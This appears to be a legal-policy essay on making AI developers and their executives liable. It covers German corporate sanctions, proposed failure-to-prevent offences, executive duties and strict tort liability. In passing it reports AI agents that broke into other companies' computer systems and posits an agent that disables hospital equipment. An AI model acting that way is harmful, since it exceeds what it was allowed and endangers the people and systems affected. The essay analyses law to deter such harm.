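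Prosecution would have been compulsory, except in minor cases and for companies that agreed to payments or reforms. Lemasson doubted that a requirement with so many exceptions would deter much.

The draft also rewarded companies that investigated themselves. The court could halve the maximum fine if the company contributed substantially to solving the case, cooperated fully and without interruption, handed over the essential documents and treated the employees it interviewed fairly. The investigators also had to be separate from the company's defence lawyers.

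For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would have been €2 billion. If the authorities also confiscated the €300 million gain, a 13 per cent chance of a sanction would have been enough to deter it, against about 88 per cent under the 2026 bill. With the reduction for an internal investigation, the chance needed would have been 23 per cent. Averaging turnover over three years would have helped fast-growing firms, though. A developer whose turnover went from €2 billion to €8 billion to €20 billion would have had an average of €10 billion, which would have halved its maximum fine. The draft also applied only to crimes, so it would not have covered a skipped test that was not a crime.

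Lawyers and business associations led the opposition. The Federal Bar objected above all to separating the investigators from the defence, because a company would have to pay for two investigations and prosecutors could seize the results of one of them. Other critics said turnover does not measure what a company can afford, which is a fair complaint about an AI developer with large sales and larger losses. An association of family businesses argued that the law was badly timed because companies needed help to recover from the pandemic. Two committees of the Bundesrat recommended rejecting the bill outright, but the full chamber only asked for amendments.

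The government introduced the bill in the Bundestag, the lower house, in October 2020, but it stalled there for months. In June 2021 Jan-Marco Luczak, a CDU politician, said that his party and the CSU had "buried" it. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Lieferkettengesetz kommt, Verbandssanktionengesetz geht* (2021), he blamed disagreement over internal investigations, and especially the lack of protection for documents against seizure. The SPD justice minister complained that the conservatives had broken the coalition agreement by refusing to debate the bill in parliament.

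Kubiciel (2022), in *Das Verbandssanktionengesetz in der Diskussion*, thinks party politics and business interests decided the fate of the German corporate sanctions bill. On 22 April 2020, the day the justice ministry officially published the draft, the coalition's leaders promised to avoid new burdens on companies during the pandemic. The promise was vague enough to justify postponing any disputed bill until the end of the parliamentary term. The conservatives had also just accepted a costly law on human rights in supply chains, and an election was due in September 2021. The old objection that a company cannot be guilty played little part, partly because the draft used the neutral word "sanctions" instead of "punishment".

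### An offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system

Extending ordinary criminal law to companies would still leave a gap where an AI system did the damage and no human committed a crime. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposed a new offence to fill it, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, points out that English and American law both attribute a human's guilty mind to the company. An AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so there may be nothing to attribute.

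Under his proposal, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whether or not the system knew or intended anything
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, where deployment includes internal use as well as public release

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

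Slabe took the structure from section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation commits an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The organisation has to prove this because it holds the evidence. A British prosecutor must still prove that a person committed fraud. Slabe's main change is to require harm instead of an underlying crime, so nobody has to decide whether a machine's behaviour amounts to burglary or sabotage.

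He considered making companies guilty regardless of their precautions and rejected the idea. American courts mostly reserve strict criminal liability for regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could show it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation the offence is meant to express. Strict liability would also discourage careful developers from doing useful work, and he expects legislators would be reluctant to pass it. He accepts strict liability elsewhere, including for compensation claims and for regulatory breaches such as releasing a model without a required audit.

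The proposal has advantages for controlling catastrophic practices. It covers developers' internal use of AI, whereas the AI Act's application to such use is disputed. A prosecution would also expose the developer's safeguards to public scrutiny, and a conviction could support an order to withdraw a model or a period of supervised reform.

The offence's weakness is that it requires harm. A developer that skips the weapons test commits no offence if no harm follows. Suppose that one skipped test in twenty leads to harm above the threshold and that prosecutors win half of those cases. The chance of conviction is then 2.5 per cent, and the fine must exceed €12 billion, or 60 per cent of the developer's turnover, to outweigh a gain of €300 million. A low threshold would help, because prosecutors could act on small incidents before a large one. Slabe expects few convictions in any case and hopes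 that the offence would change industry practice, but this depends on developers taking seriously a threat that they seldom see carried out.

### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would keep the existing rules and widen what counts as the company's own conduct. American companies answer for their employees' conduct because they control it and benefit from it. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that both reasons apply to algorithms. It gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. If the law treated the car's conduct as Uber's, they could at least say that the company had struck her. Diamantis rejects making the algorithm itself a defendant, because it can't be jailed and has no money to pay.

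*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) would hold a company liable for an algorithm's criminal or civil harms, just as if the algorithm were a human employee, when the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from what it does. Control includes the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Diamantis also requires benefit because he thinks that liability for everyone with any such power would go too far.

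Most crimes also require a state of mind, and Diamantis would have courts infer it from a company's pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove. With catastrophic practices, the first disaster may be the only one, which would leave no pattern to find. He also objects that a rule of attribution takes no account of the company's precautions, so a careful developer is as guilty as a reckless one.

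Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, takes a position between the two. He accepts Diamantis's test of control and benefit but would punish a company only if it was at least negligent in designing, training or supervising the system. In his view the wrong is the company's defective organisation, such as letting a system go on learning without monitoring it. He warns that strict criminal liability would hold back a generally useful technology. Unlike Slabe, who would make the company prove its care, Weigend wants proof of the company's negligence. This difference could decide many cases, since the reasons for a model's behaviour are often obscure even to its developer.

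### The economists' reply

In 1996, Vikramaditya Khanna's *Corporate Criminal Liability: What Purpose Does It Serve?* and Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes's *Corporate Crime* questioned whether corporate criminal liability had any use. Friedman sets out both American articles before answering them. Khanna starts from the fact that a company cannot go to prison. Fines, probation, exclusion from contracts and loss of a licence are all available in civil proceedings, or a legislature can make them available. When the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction in 1909, public agencies had few civil powers, and criminal law was probably the only way to control large companies. Agencies can now demand documents and testimony without a criminal charge.

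Khanna then argues that the criminal route costs more. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is worth its expense when it keeps innocent people out of prison, but a company cannot be imprisoned. Stigma is also more wasteful than a fine, because a fine transfers money to the state, while business lost through a bad reputation may benefit nobody. And stigma may not work where it is most needed. Customers avoid a firm that cheated them, but they have less reason to avoid one that polluted somebody else's river. An AI developer's business customers might likewise keep buying after news of a skipped weapons test, although its researchers, who can easily find other jobs, might leave.

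Fischel and Sykes add that too much deterrence is wasteful, because a company that fears a conviction will spend more on monitoring its staff than the harm justifies. They thought that prosecuting Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill achieved nothing, even though the damage was large.

This last argument is weak against catastrophic practices, where the harm justifies a great deal of monitoring. The argument from cost is weaker in Germany than in America because German authorities already impose corporate fines under rules of criminal procedure, so they bear much of the burden of a criminal process without getting a conviction. Khanna's main point, that a legislature can attach almost any sanction to a civil or administrative case, still holds.

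Khanna suspected that companies secretly prefer corporate crime laws. *Corporate Crime Legislation* (Khanna 2004) argues that such laws sometimes shift criminal liability from managers to their firms, and that people who want more deterrence should prefer civil liability and liability for managers. Khanna's *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* notes that American companies rarely lobby against these laws. German companies, however, lobbied hard against the 2020 draft, which suggests that they expected it to hurt them, though much of their complaint was about paperwork and internal investigations.

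### Whether a company needs guilt

The other reply to Slabe and Diamantis is the old German argument from guilt. Weigend still doubts that a company can properly be blamed morally, because it has no conscience. He sees corporate criminal liability as a product of pragmatism and concludes that choosing between private claims, criminal law and something in between is a question of policy.

Kubiciel asks why a concept of guilt that scholars developed for human beings should govern companies, and why one school's version of it should bind an elected parliament. German law punished towns, guilds and other corporations from the Middle Ages until the late eighteenth century, so the maxim that companies cannot commit crimes is not an ancient German principle. He also argues that if companies cannot deserve a sanction, section 30 and the EU's competition fines would also be illegitimate.

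German law already reproaches companies to some extent, because section 17 of the Act on Regulatory Offences bases the size of a fine on the gravity of the offence and the degree of reproach. This weakens any defence of the maxim that says these fines express no blame. The guilt objection is now a reason to draft carefully and to require some fault in the company's organisation, as both Slabe and Weigend do.

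### An administrative version

Germany could enact Slabe's offence without convicting anybody. Parliament would have to place the duty on the company itself, because section 30 requires an offence by a leading person. It would also have to base the maximum fine on turnover, as German competition law already does. The defence of reasonable precautions would carry over unchanged. The reversed burden of proof would be open to challenge whether the offence was labelled criminal or administrative, since a fine of that size would count as criminal under the Engel criteria. A well-drafted rule might survive, because the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Salabiaku* (1988) that a state may presume some facts against a defendant within reasonable limits. The offence would also have to avoid duplicating duties that only the Commission can enforce under the AI Act.

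The simplest way to adopt Diamantis's idea in Germany would be to extend section 130, the rule on neglected supervision, from employees to AI systems. The amended section would apply where managers had neglected to supervise a system whose conduct would have been an offence if a person had done it. This would keep the negligence requirement that Weigend wants, and the company would pay under section 30.

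Either version could also punish the failure to take a precaution even if no harm resulted. Criminal law can do that too, so the improvement would come from rewriting the offence, not from whether it is labelled criminal.

The company would escape a criminal record and the formal condemnation that Friedman values. Parliament could make up for most of the other losses by passing laws that oblige authorities to investigate serious AI cases, require public hearings and let courts appoint monitors. Legal assistance would remain harder to get outside the EU. Within the EU, the European Investigation Order lets one state's authorities obtain evidence in another, and it also covers administrative cases that can go before a criminal court.

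Being unable to convict companies matters more if the criminal label deters by itself. An administrative label might make the law easier to pass, but the 2020 draft failed even though it avoided the word "punishment."

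## The case for holding executives personally liable

The dispute over whether a corporation can be guilty does not arise when the defendant is a human being. German courts can imprison a company's managers even though they cannot convict the company, and some American critics of corporate criminal liability want the same arrangement in the United States.

### Who pays and who decides

*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a note in the online edition of the William & Mary Law Review, argues that the threat of punishment works only on people, because only people make choices. Its main example is Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility. In 2018 one of PG&E's badly maintained power lines started a fire that killed 85 people. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in June 2020, under a deal that limited its criminal fine to $3.5 million. It also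 agreed to pay almost $2 billion in civil fines and about $13.5 billion to the victims of several fires. Three months after the plea, its equipment started another fire, which killed four people, and dozens more fires have followed.

The note's explanation is that the company pays the penalty for its managers' choices. A chief executive who neglects maintenance to raise profits may earn a larger bonus, while shareholders, customers and staff bear any fine. She could lose her job, but insurance covers her civil liability. Executives can even offer prosecutors the company's guilty plea to avoid being charged themselves. Internal discipline is an unreliable remedy because the executives who most need it often design it.

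PG&E is only one company, so its case is limited evidence. Old power lines take years to repair, so a fire three months after the plea does not show that the managers ignored the plea. PG&E is also a regulated monopoly, and it included $15.1 billion of wildfire costs in its prices between 2019 and 2023. An AI developer with competitors could not pass on its fines so easily. But in any large company, the people who make decisions are largely separate from those who pay the fines. That separation may be greater at an AI developer, where a founder's fame can depend on releasing a model before a rival does.

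The note would abolish corporate criminal liability and instead punish the people who used the company to commit the offence, whether they carried it out or ordered it. It would also punish people who had a duty to act and chose not to. If nobody chose the violation, it would leave the matter to civil law. That is a large concession for AI, because a weapons test can be missed through a dozen small postponements that nobody thought of as a decision to skip it. Much therefore depends on whether the law has already given somebody a duty to act.

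### Why companies cannot discipline their staff enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked why the state should punish employees if it already makes the company pay for the harm. A company that has to pay has a strong incentive to discipline careless employees, but it can do little to them. Those it dismisses find other jobs, and few of those it could sue have assets that come near the damage.

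In their example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm. An employee has a 1 per cent chance of causing it if he takes care and a 4 per cent chance if he doesn't. Taking care costs him $2,000 in effort and saves $15,000 in expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold about $32,000 in pay. Carelessness therefore raises his expected loss by only about $970, which is less than the $2,000 of effort, so he takes no care. If the state can also fine him $100,000, his expected loss from carelessness rises to about $4,000, and he takes care.

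The company also gains. It has to pay staff more to accept the risk of a fine, but its total cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it has fewer accidents to pay for. Shareholders therefore have some reason to welcome personal penalties.

The sums are larger at an AI developer. Suppose its head of release will earn a €2 million bonus if a model ships this year, which is possible only if she skips the weapons test. She has a one in ten chance of being caught. If she is, her employer takes back the bonus and dismisses her, which costs her another €1 million before she finds a new job. Her expected loss is €300,000, so she skips the test. Being caught would have to cost her more than €20 million to change her mind.

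No ordinary German fine on an individual comes close to €20 million, since the ceilings are €1 million for neglected supervision and €10.8 million for a single crime. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as second-best because it is expensive for society, but they say it may be needed when an offender's assets are too small for an adequate fine or the law caps fines too low. The head of release probably does not have €20 million, and the cap prevents a fine that large even on a billionaire founder who could pay it.

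Polinsky and Shavell would make the company liable for all the harm, however careful it had been, and punish employees only for negligence. Employees who meet the standard of care then face no penalty, which gives them a strong reason to meet it, and the state may never have to imprison anyone. They saw no benefit in making the company pay more than the harm unless it might escape liability. An AI developer might escape it, and could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. Their argument supports personal penalties alongside large fines on the company, whereas the William & Mary note would drop criminal fines on the company.

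### What German law can already do to managers

German prosecutors can charge a manager with negligent killing, which carries up to five years in prison, or negligent bodily harm, which carries up to three. A manager can commit either offence by failing to act when the law requires it. In a negligent killing case involving dangerous waste, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, treated an employer's duty of care towards workers as one source of this duty to act (BGH 2009).

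The leading case on products is the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the leather-spray judgment. From late 1980, people who had used a German manufacturer's shoe and leather sprays reported coughing, fever and trouble breathing. Some needed intensive care for fluid in their lungs. The company changed the ingredients, but the reports continued. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the company's chief chemist told the directors that tests had found nothing toxic. The directors agreed to improve the warnings and commission outside tests, and to consider a recall only if those tests proved a real defect. The recall began in September 1983, after federal health authorities had intervened.

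A court in Mainz convicted four directors of the manufacturer and its sales subsidiaries. For 38 injuries that followed the meeting, the charge was dangerous bodily harm, an intentional crime. Two directors received suspended prison sentences of 18 months, another received 12 months, also suspended, and the fourth a fine. The BGH upheld the convictions with small corrections, and its reasons would cover many decisions at an AI developer:

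- Prosecutors did not have to identify the harmful ingredient, because they had ruled out every other cause of the injuries.
- A company's directors must avert the danger from a product they have put on the market, if necessary by recalling it. They could not wait for scientific certainty or for the authorities to demand a recall, and the cost was no excuse when customers' lives were at risk.
- Each director normally answers for his own department, but a crisis that affects the whole company is everyone's responsibility.
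- A director cannot escape by arguing that his colleagues would have outvoted him. He must do everything possible and reasonable to obtain the right decision.

Five years later, in a case about wood preservatives, the BGH (1995) accepted that a court may find a causal link even if scientists disagree about it. The directors of an AI company could not defend themselves merely by saying that nobody understands why their model behaves as it does. If they kept an AI agent running after several reports that it had disabled hospital equipment, they would be in serious danger of conviction under the leather-spray judgment.

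This kind of liability would not help much before the first injury. The spray makers had months of warnings, and by the time of the meeting they knew of the danger and had to decide whether to recall the product. With a stolen model or an engineered virus, the first report of harm might be of a catastrophe. A developer also cannot recall a model once criminals have copied its files.

Directors can also be liable to their own company. A German director must ensure that the company obeys the law, and must compensate it for losses caused by a breach of duty. The best-known example is the Siemens bribery scandal. *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten im Praxistest* (Fleischer, 2014) describes how Siemens paid bribes abroad from secret funds, and later through sham consultancy contracts, while board members received repeated warnings. In 2008 the supervisory board demanded compensation from former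 managers, nine of whom settled. Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the former finance director, rejected a €4 million settlement, and Siemens sued him for €15 million. Most of that was the fee of the American law firm that had investigated the secret funds, and €2.15 million was a suspicious payment to a recipient in Nigeria.

In December 2013 the regional court in Munich awarded Siemens the full amount. It held that the whole board was responsible for preventing violations. The board could delegate the daily work but had to check that the compliance system worked, and a member who learned of repeated violations had to press his colleagues to fix it. Neubürger appealed, and the parties settled out of court. Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* (2023) reports that in 2022 a higher court in Nuremberg applied similar duties to the directors of a limited liability company, the usual legal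 form of a German start-up.

A director's liability to the company covers AI practices that criminal law misses. A director who lets a developer skip a test required by the EU AI Act breaches his duty to the company even if nobody gets hurt. He cannot defend himself by showing that the early release made money because, according to the law firm CMS, the BGH has held that profit for the company does not excuse a breach. But the company must have suffered a loss, and someone must be willing to sue, which is unlikely when the director is a founder who owns most of the shares.

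The biggest loss might be the company's own fine, and German lawyers disagree about whether the company can recover it from a director. In the case before the BGH, a manager had taken part in a steel cartel for 13 years. The cartel authority fined his companies €4.1 million and him €126,000, according to Heuking's *Are managing directors liable for cartel fines against the company?* (2025), and the companies sought to recover their fine from him. Opponents say this would defeat the purpose of a corporate fine. According to FGvW, another law firm, they worry that the manager's liability insurer would end up paying, so neither the company nor the manager would lose much money. Schilling-Schulz (2025), in *Geschäftsführerhaftung für Kartellgeldbußen gg das Unternehmen*, lists the further objection that a manager who has already paid his own fine would be punished twice.

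In February 2025 the BGH asked the EU Court of Justice whether European competition law forbids companies from reclaiming competition fines from their directors. The question was still open when Heuking's *Recourse against managing directors for fines* (2026) reported that a Frankfurt court had held board members liable for corporate fines under capital-market law. If companies could reclaim AI Act fines too, a €600 million fine would ruin an uninsured director. That would be disproportionate for a careless director, and it might deter a reckless one no more than a €20 million claim would, because either would bankrupt him.

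### The responsible corporate officer and the senior manager

All these German rules depend on an injury, a subordinate's violation or a loss to the company. American food and drug law instead attaches liability to a person's position. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager who had the power to prevent certain violations can go to prison for them even without having known about them.

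The US Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought medicines from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some were mislabelled or too weak. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. It reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves against bad medicine, so the law may put the risk on the person in a position to check.

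*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one, and wrote to him both times. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. A manager can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, though the statute allowed prison.

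Germany could not copy this exactly, because its constitution forbids punishment without personal fault, but it could require proof of negligence. That would probably have made no difference in Park's case, because an executive who has received a letter about rats in one warehouse should ask about the others.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime works mainly through a regulator, which avoids the argument about guilt. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when investigators found that senior managers at the failed banks seemed to have had no clearly defined individual responsibilities. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval before taking up the post. The firm must also give the regulator a written statement of each manager's responsibilities, so that no important task is left unassigned.

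If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area. It has to prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the violation. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but dropped that rule before it took effect. The regulator can impose unlimited fines on managers and ban them from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

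Since 2014, bank managers in Germany have faced up to five years in prison if they disobey the supervisor's order to repair defective risk management and thereby endanger the bank's survival. The order puts managers on notice, which makes guilt easy to prove, but the supervisor has to discover the defect first.

### A duty for AI executives

The biggest developers already have internal rules on who approves what. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of safety staff advises, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave similar decisions to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to define who is responsible for large-scale risks at each level of the company. None of these arrangements makes the people who approve decisions legally liable for them.

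A statute could borrow the British list of responsibilities. It would require each developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to assign three decisions to members of its top management and register those managers' names with the regulator.

| Decision | What the named executive must take reasonable steps to ensure | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff test for dangerous abilities at set points, and stop training if the results cross a limit fixed beforehand | Letting training continue after a missed test |
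| Security | The model's files have protection that meets the regulator's standard, and the regulator hears of any theft promptly | Leaving a known weakness open to save time |
| Release, including use inside the company | Nobody uses the model until the required tests are complete and the regulator has the true results | Approving release without the weapons test |

An executive who negligently failed in one of these duties would commit a regulatory offence and pay a fine linked to income. Deliberately failing in a duty, or falsifying a result, would be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, the same maximum that German bankers face. Neither offence would require harm or, unlike the banking offence, a prior official order. The regulator could also ban the offender from similar posts.

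In Germany, making executives personally liable would also let prosecutors fine the company and take back its €300 million gain. Section 30 OWiG requires an offence by a leading person before a company can be fined, and approving the release without the weapons test would become such an offence.

The obstacle is that a German statute punishing people for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models could conflict with the Commission's sole power to enforce those duties. Amending the Act would be a cleaner solution. Alternatively, Germany might start with models that developers use only internally, where it is unclear how far the Act applies.

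### Bills that would punish individuals

Few AI laws hold individuals personally liable. The EU AI Act fines providers of general-purpose models, and the safety statutes that California and New York adopted in 2025 impose civil penalties on developers. Italy's planned offence of failing to take safety measures would apply to individuals, but the government still has to draft it.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by introducing a bill to ban superintelligent AI. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compares this with the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Congress has not passed the bill. It punishes people for building forbidden systems,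 so it would not obviously apply to an executive who skipped a test on a permitted one.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their AI agents break into computers, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the aim as giving companies a stronger incentive to prevent such attacks, which suggests that individual managers are not the main target. Florida's attorney general has also focused on companies, proposing criminal penalties for those whose AI products help someone commit a crime, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

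Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, wants personal consequences for those who knowingly put the public at risk. Including "knowingly" in a statute would be a mistake, because it would reward executives for not asking about test results. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, thinks existing law is enough if prosecutors are willing to use it against AI companies and their managers. But the comparison weakens his argument, because drunk drivers commit an offence by driving, even if they hit no one, and no such offence exists yet for most dangerous AI practices.

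### Objections to personal liability

In a large company, knowledge may be spread so widely that no one person knows enough to be guilty. Polinsky and Shavell observed that this weakens deterrence, because a member of a team may expect that his employer will never trace a mistake to him. Naming the responsible executive in advance solves much of the problem, since prosecutors then have to ask only what she did to keep herself informed. If she had sensible checks in place and her subordinates hid a failed test from her, she should not be held liable, and prosecutors should investigate the subordinates.

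A company might also pick a scapegoat, such as a safety manager with an impressive title and no power to stop anything, and this fear is realistic. According to Wohnungswirtschaft heute (2014), a housing trade magazine, the BGH considers that a compliance officer normally has a duty to prevent crimes by the company against its business partners. The Mainz court convicted the spray maker's chief chemist for advising the directors badly, and the BGH acquitted him only on appeal. The statute should therefore require the named executive to belong to top management and hold written authority to halt training or release. The other directors would keep the duty to supervise that the Munich court enforced against Neubürger, and the regulator could reject an unsuitable candidate, as in Britain.

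Insurance is a stronger objection to civil liability than to punishment, partly because an insurer cannot serve an executive's prison sentence. German stock corporations that insure their board members must make them pay at least 10 per cent of any loss themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. That is little compared with a large bonus. Polinsky and Shavell would let companies reimburse their staff as long as the two together pay for the whole harm, a condition no developer could meet after a catastrophe. A statute could bar companies from insuring their staff against fines, as the British financial regulator does, and from reimbursing them.

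Many of the relevant executives live in California. The United States extradites people to Germany only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and a breach of an AI executive's duty would probably not qualify. In the other direction, Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, and Volkswagen's former chief executive never stood trial there. The AI Act already requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but this can be little more than a postal address. Lawmakers could require providers to appoint a senior manager who lives in the EU and has the power to withdraw the model from the European market. A court could then punish that manager for a bad release in Europe, but the people in San Francisco who decide about training and security would remain out of reach except when they travel.

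Finally, good people might refuse the job. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that courts make mistakes, and that staff who fear a wrongful finding of negligence may be too cautious or avoid worthwhile activities. Too much caution matters less when the activity could kill thousands of people. The worry is that careful candidates might turn the post down and reckless ones take it. It would help if the regulator stated clearly which steps count as reasonable. Higher pay would also help, and would cost little next to a €300 million gain. British banks have continued to find chief executives since 2016, though they pay them very well.

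Personal liability would also help a careful executive resist pressure to release a model. A head of release who could go to prison for signing off on it has a good reason to refuse, and her chief executive would then have to overrule her in writing or replace her. The statute should require the developer to report any such replacement to the regulator, and let the departing executive tell the regulator why she left.

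## The case for civil liability and compulsory insurance

A civil claim can compensate the people a dangerous model has hurt, which punishing an executive does not do. Victims can bring one even if no prosecutor or regulator acts. Civil liability also avoids the German argument about corporate guilt, because a court can order a company to pay for damage without blaming it.

Scholars disagree about how much to expect from tort law, the body of rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give it a supporting role behind regulation. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

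### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence case the victim must prove that the defendant was careless. Weil thinks courts look for carelessness too narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests before release, but probably not whether anyone should have released a powerful model that its own makers did not understand.

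American law has a stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Anyone who engages in one must pay for the harm that results from the danger, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of poorly understood AI systems the same way.

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken every known precaution, so it would have a reason to delay a release as well as to test more. Regulators would not need to know which precautions work, which developers know more about than they do. Weil responds to the concern that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that a model worth more than the harm it risks can still earn enough to cover the expected damages, and that society should want the developer to wait if it can't.

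Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that American courts would go this far on their own. Judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. The rule covers a firm that blasts a tunnel, for example, but normally not the firm that sold it the dynamite. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access looks more like the blasting firm. Publishing the model's files for anyone to download looks more like selling dynamite, although it may create the larger risk.

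Dynamite is also better understood than AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite does harm within predictable limits, whereas it may be impossible to identify the flaw in an AI system. That is a serious problem for any rule that makes the victim prove a defect. Weil's rule doesn't require that proof, but the difficulty of finding flaws still weakens a developer's incentive to take particular precautions. If the developer can't tell which precautions reduce the danger, it can be confident of lowering its expected damages only by holding the model back.

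German judges could not adopt Weil's rule on their own. Germany also makes the owner of a pet tiger pay for harm the animal causes, however careful the owner was, and it has similar rules for railways, cars and nuclear plants. But parliament has to name each activity these rules cover, and the courts refuse to extend the list by analogy.

### A model bill for American states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statute that states could copy. Its drafter was Alex Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It declares the development and release of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, to be abnormally dangerous. Its main rules are these:

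- The developer is strictly liable if its model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.
- It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, a figure each state could adjust, and companies that direct such a developer's work from day to day.
- If several developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and that developer can then seek contributions from the rest.
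- A developer that publishes a model's files answers for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it for the next five years.
- No developer can defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the bill to its customers.

Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this by arguing that the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories, where victims cannot get it. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is often the hardest part. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

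Because of its thresholds, the main bill would not cover a model that killed 99 people, and the victims would have to rely on other law. A companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would help them by classing frontier models as products. The main bill concentrates on disasters that a developer may be unable to pay for, yet it neither requires insurance nor provides for punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish and deter.

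Some legislators want to limit liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements would also satisfy the conditions. A developer that met the conditions would owe victims nothing even if it had carelessly skipped a weapons test. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

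### What European law offers the victims

The EU has gone further than most American states in making software companies pay without proof of negligence. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. Germany's government bill is the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Parliament passed the reform in October, as the coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). According to PwC's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December. AI models already on sale stay under the 1989 law.

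Software, including AI, now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after sale as long as it can update the product. The victim's compensation is not reduced if someone else, such as a terrorist, contributed to the harm.

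The directive addresses the evidence problem. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In Germany, DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) objected to the disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness.

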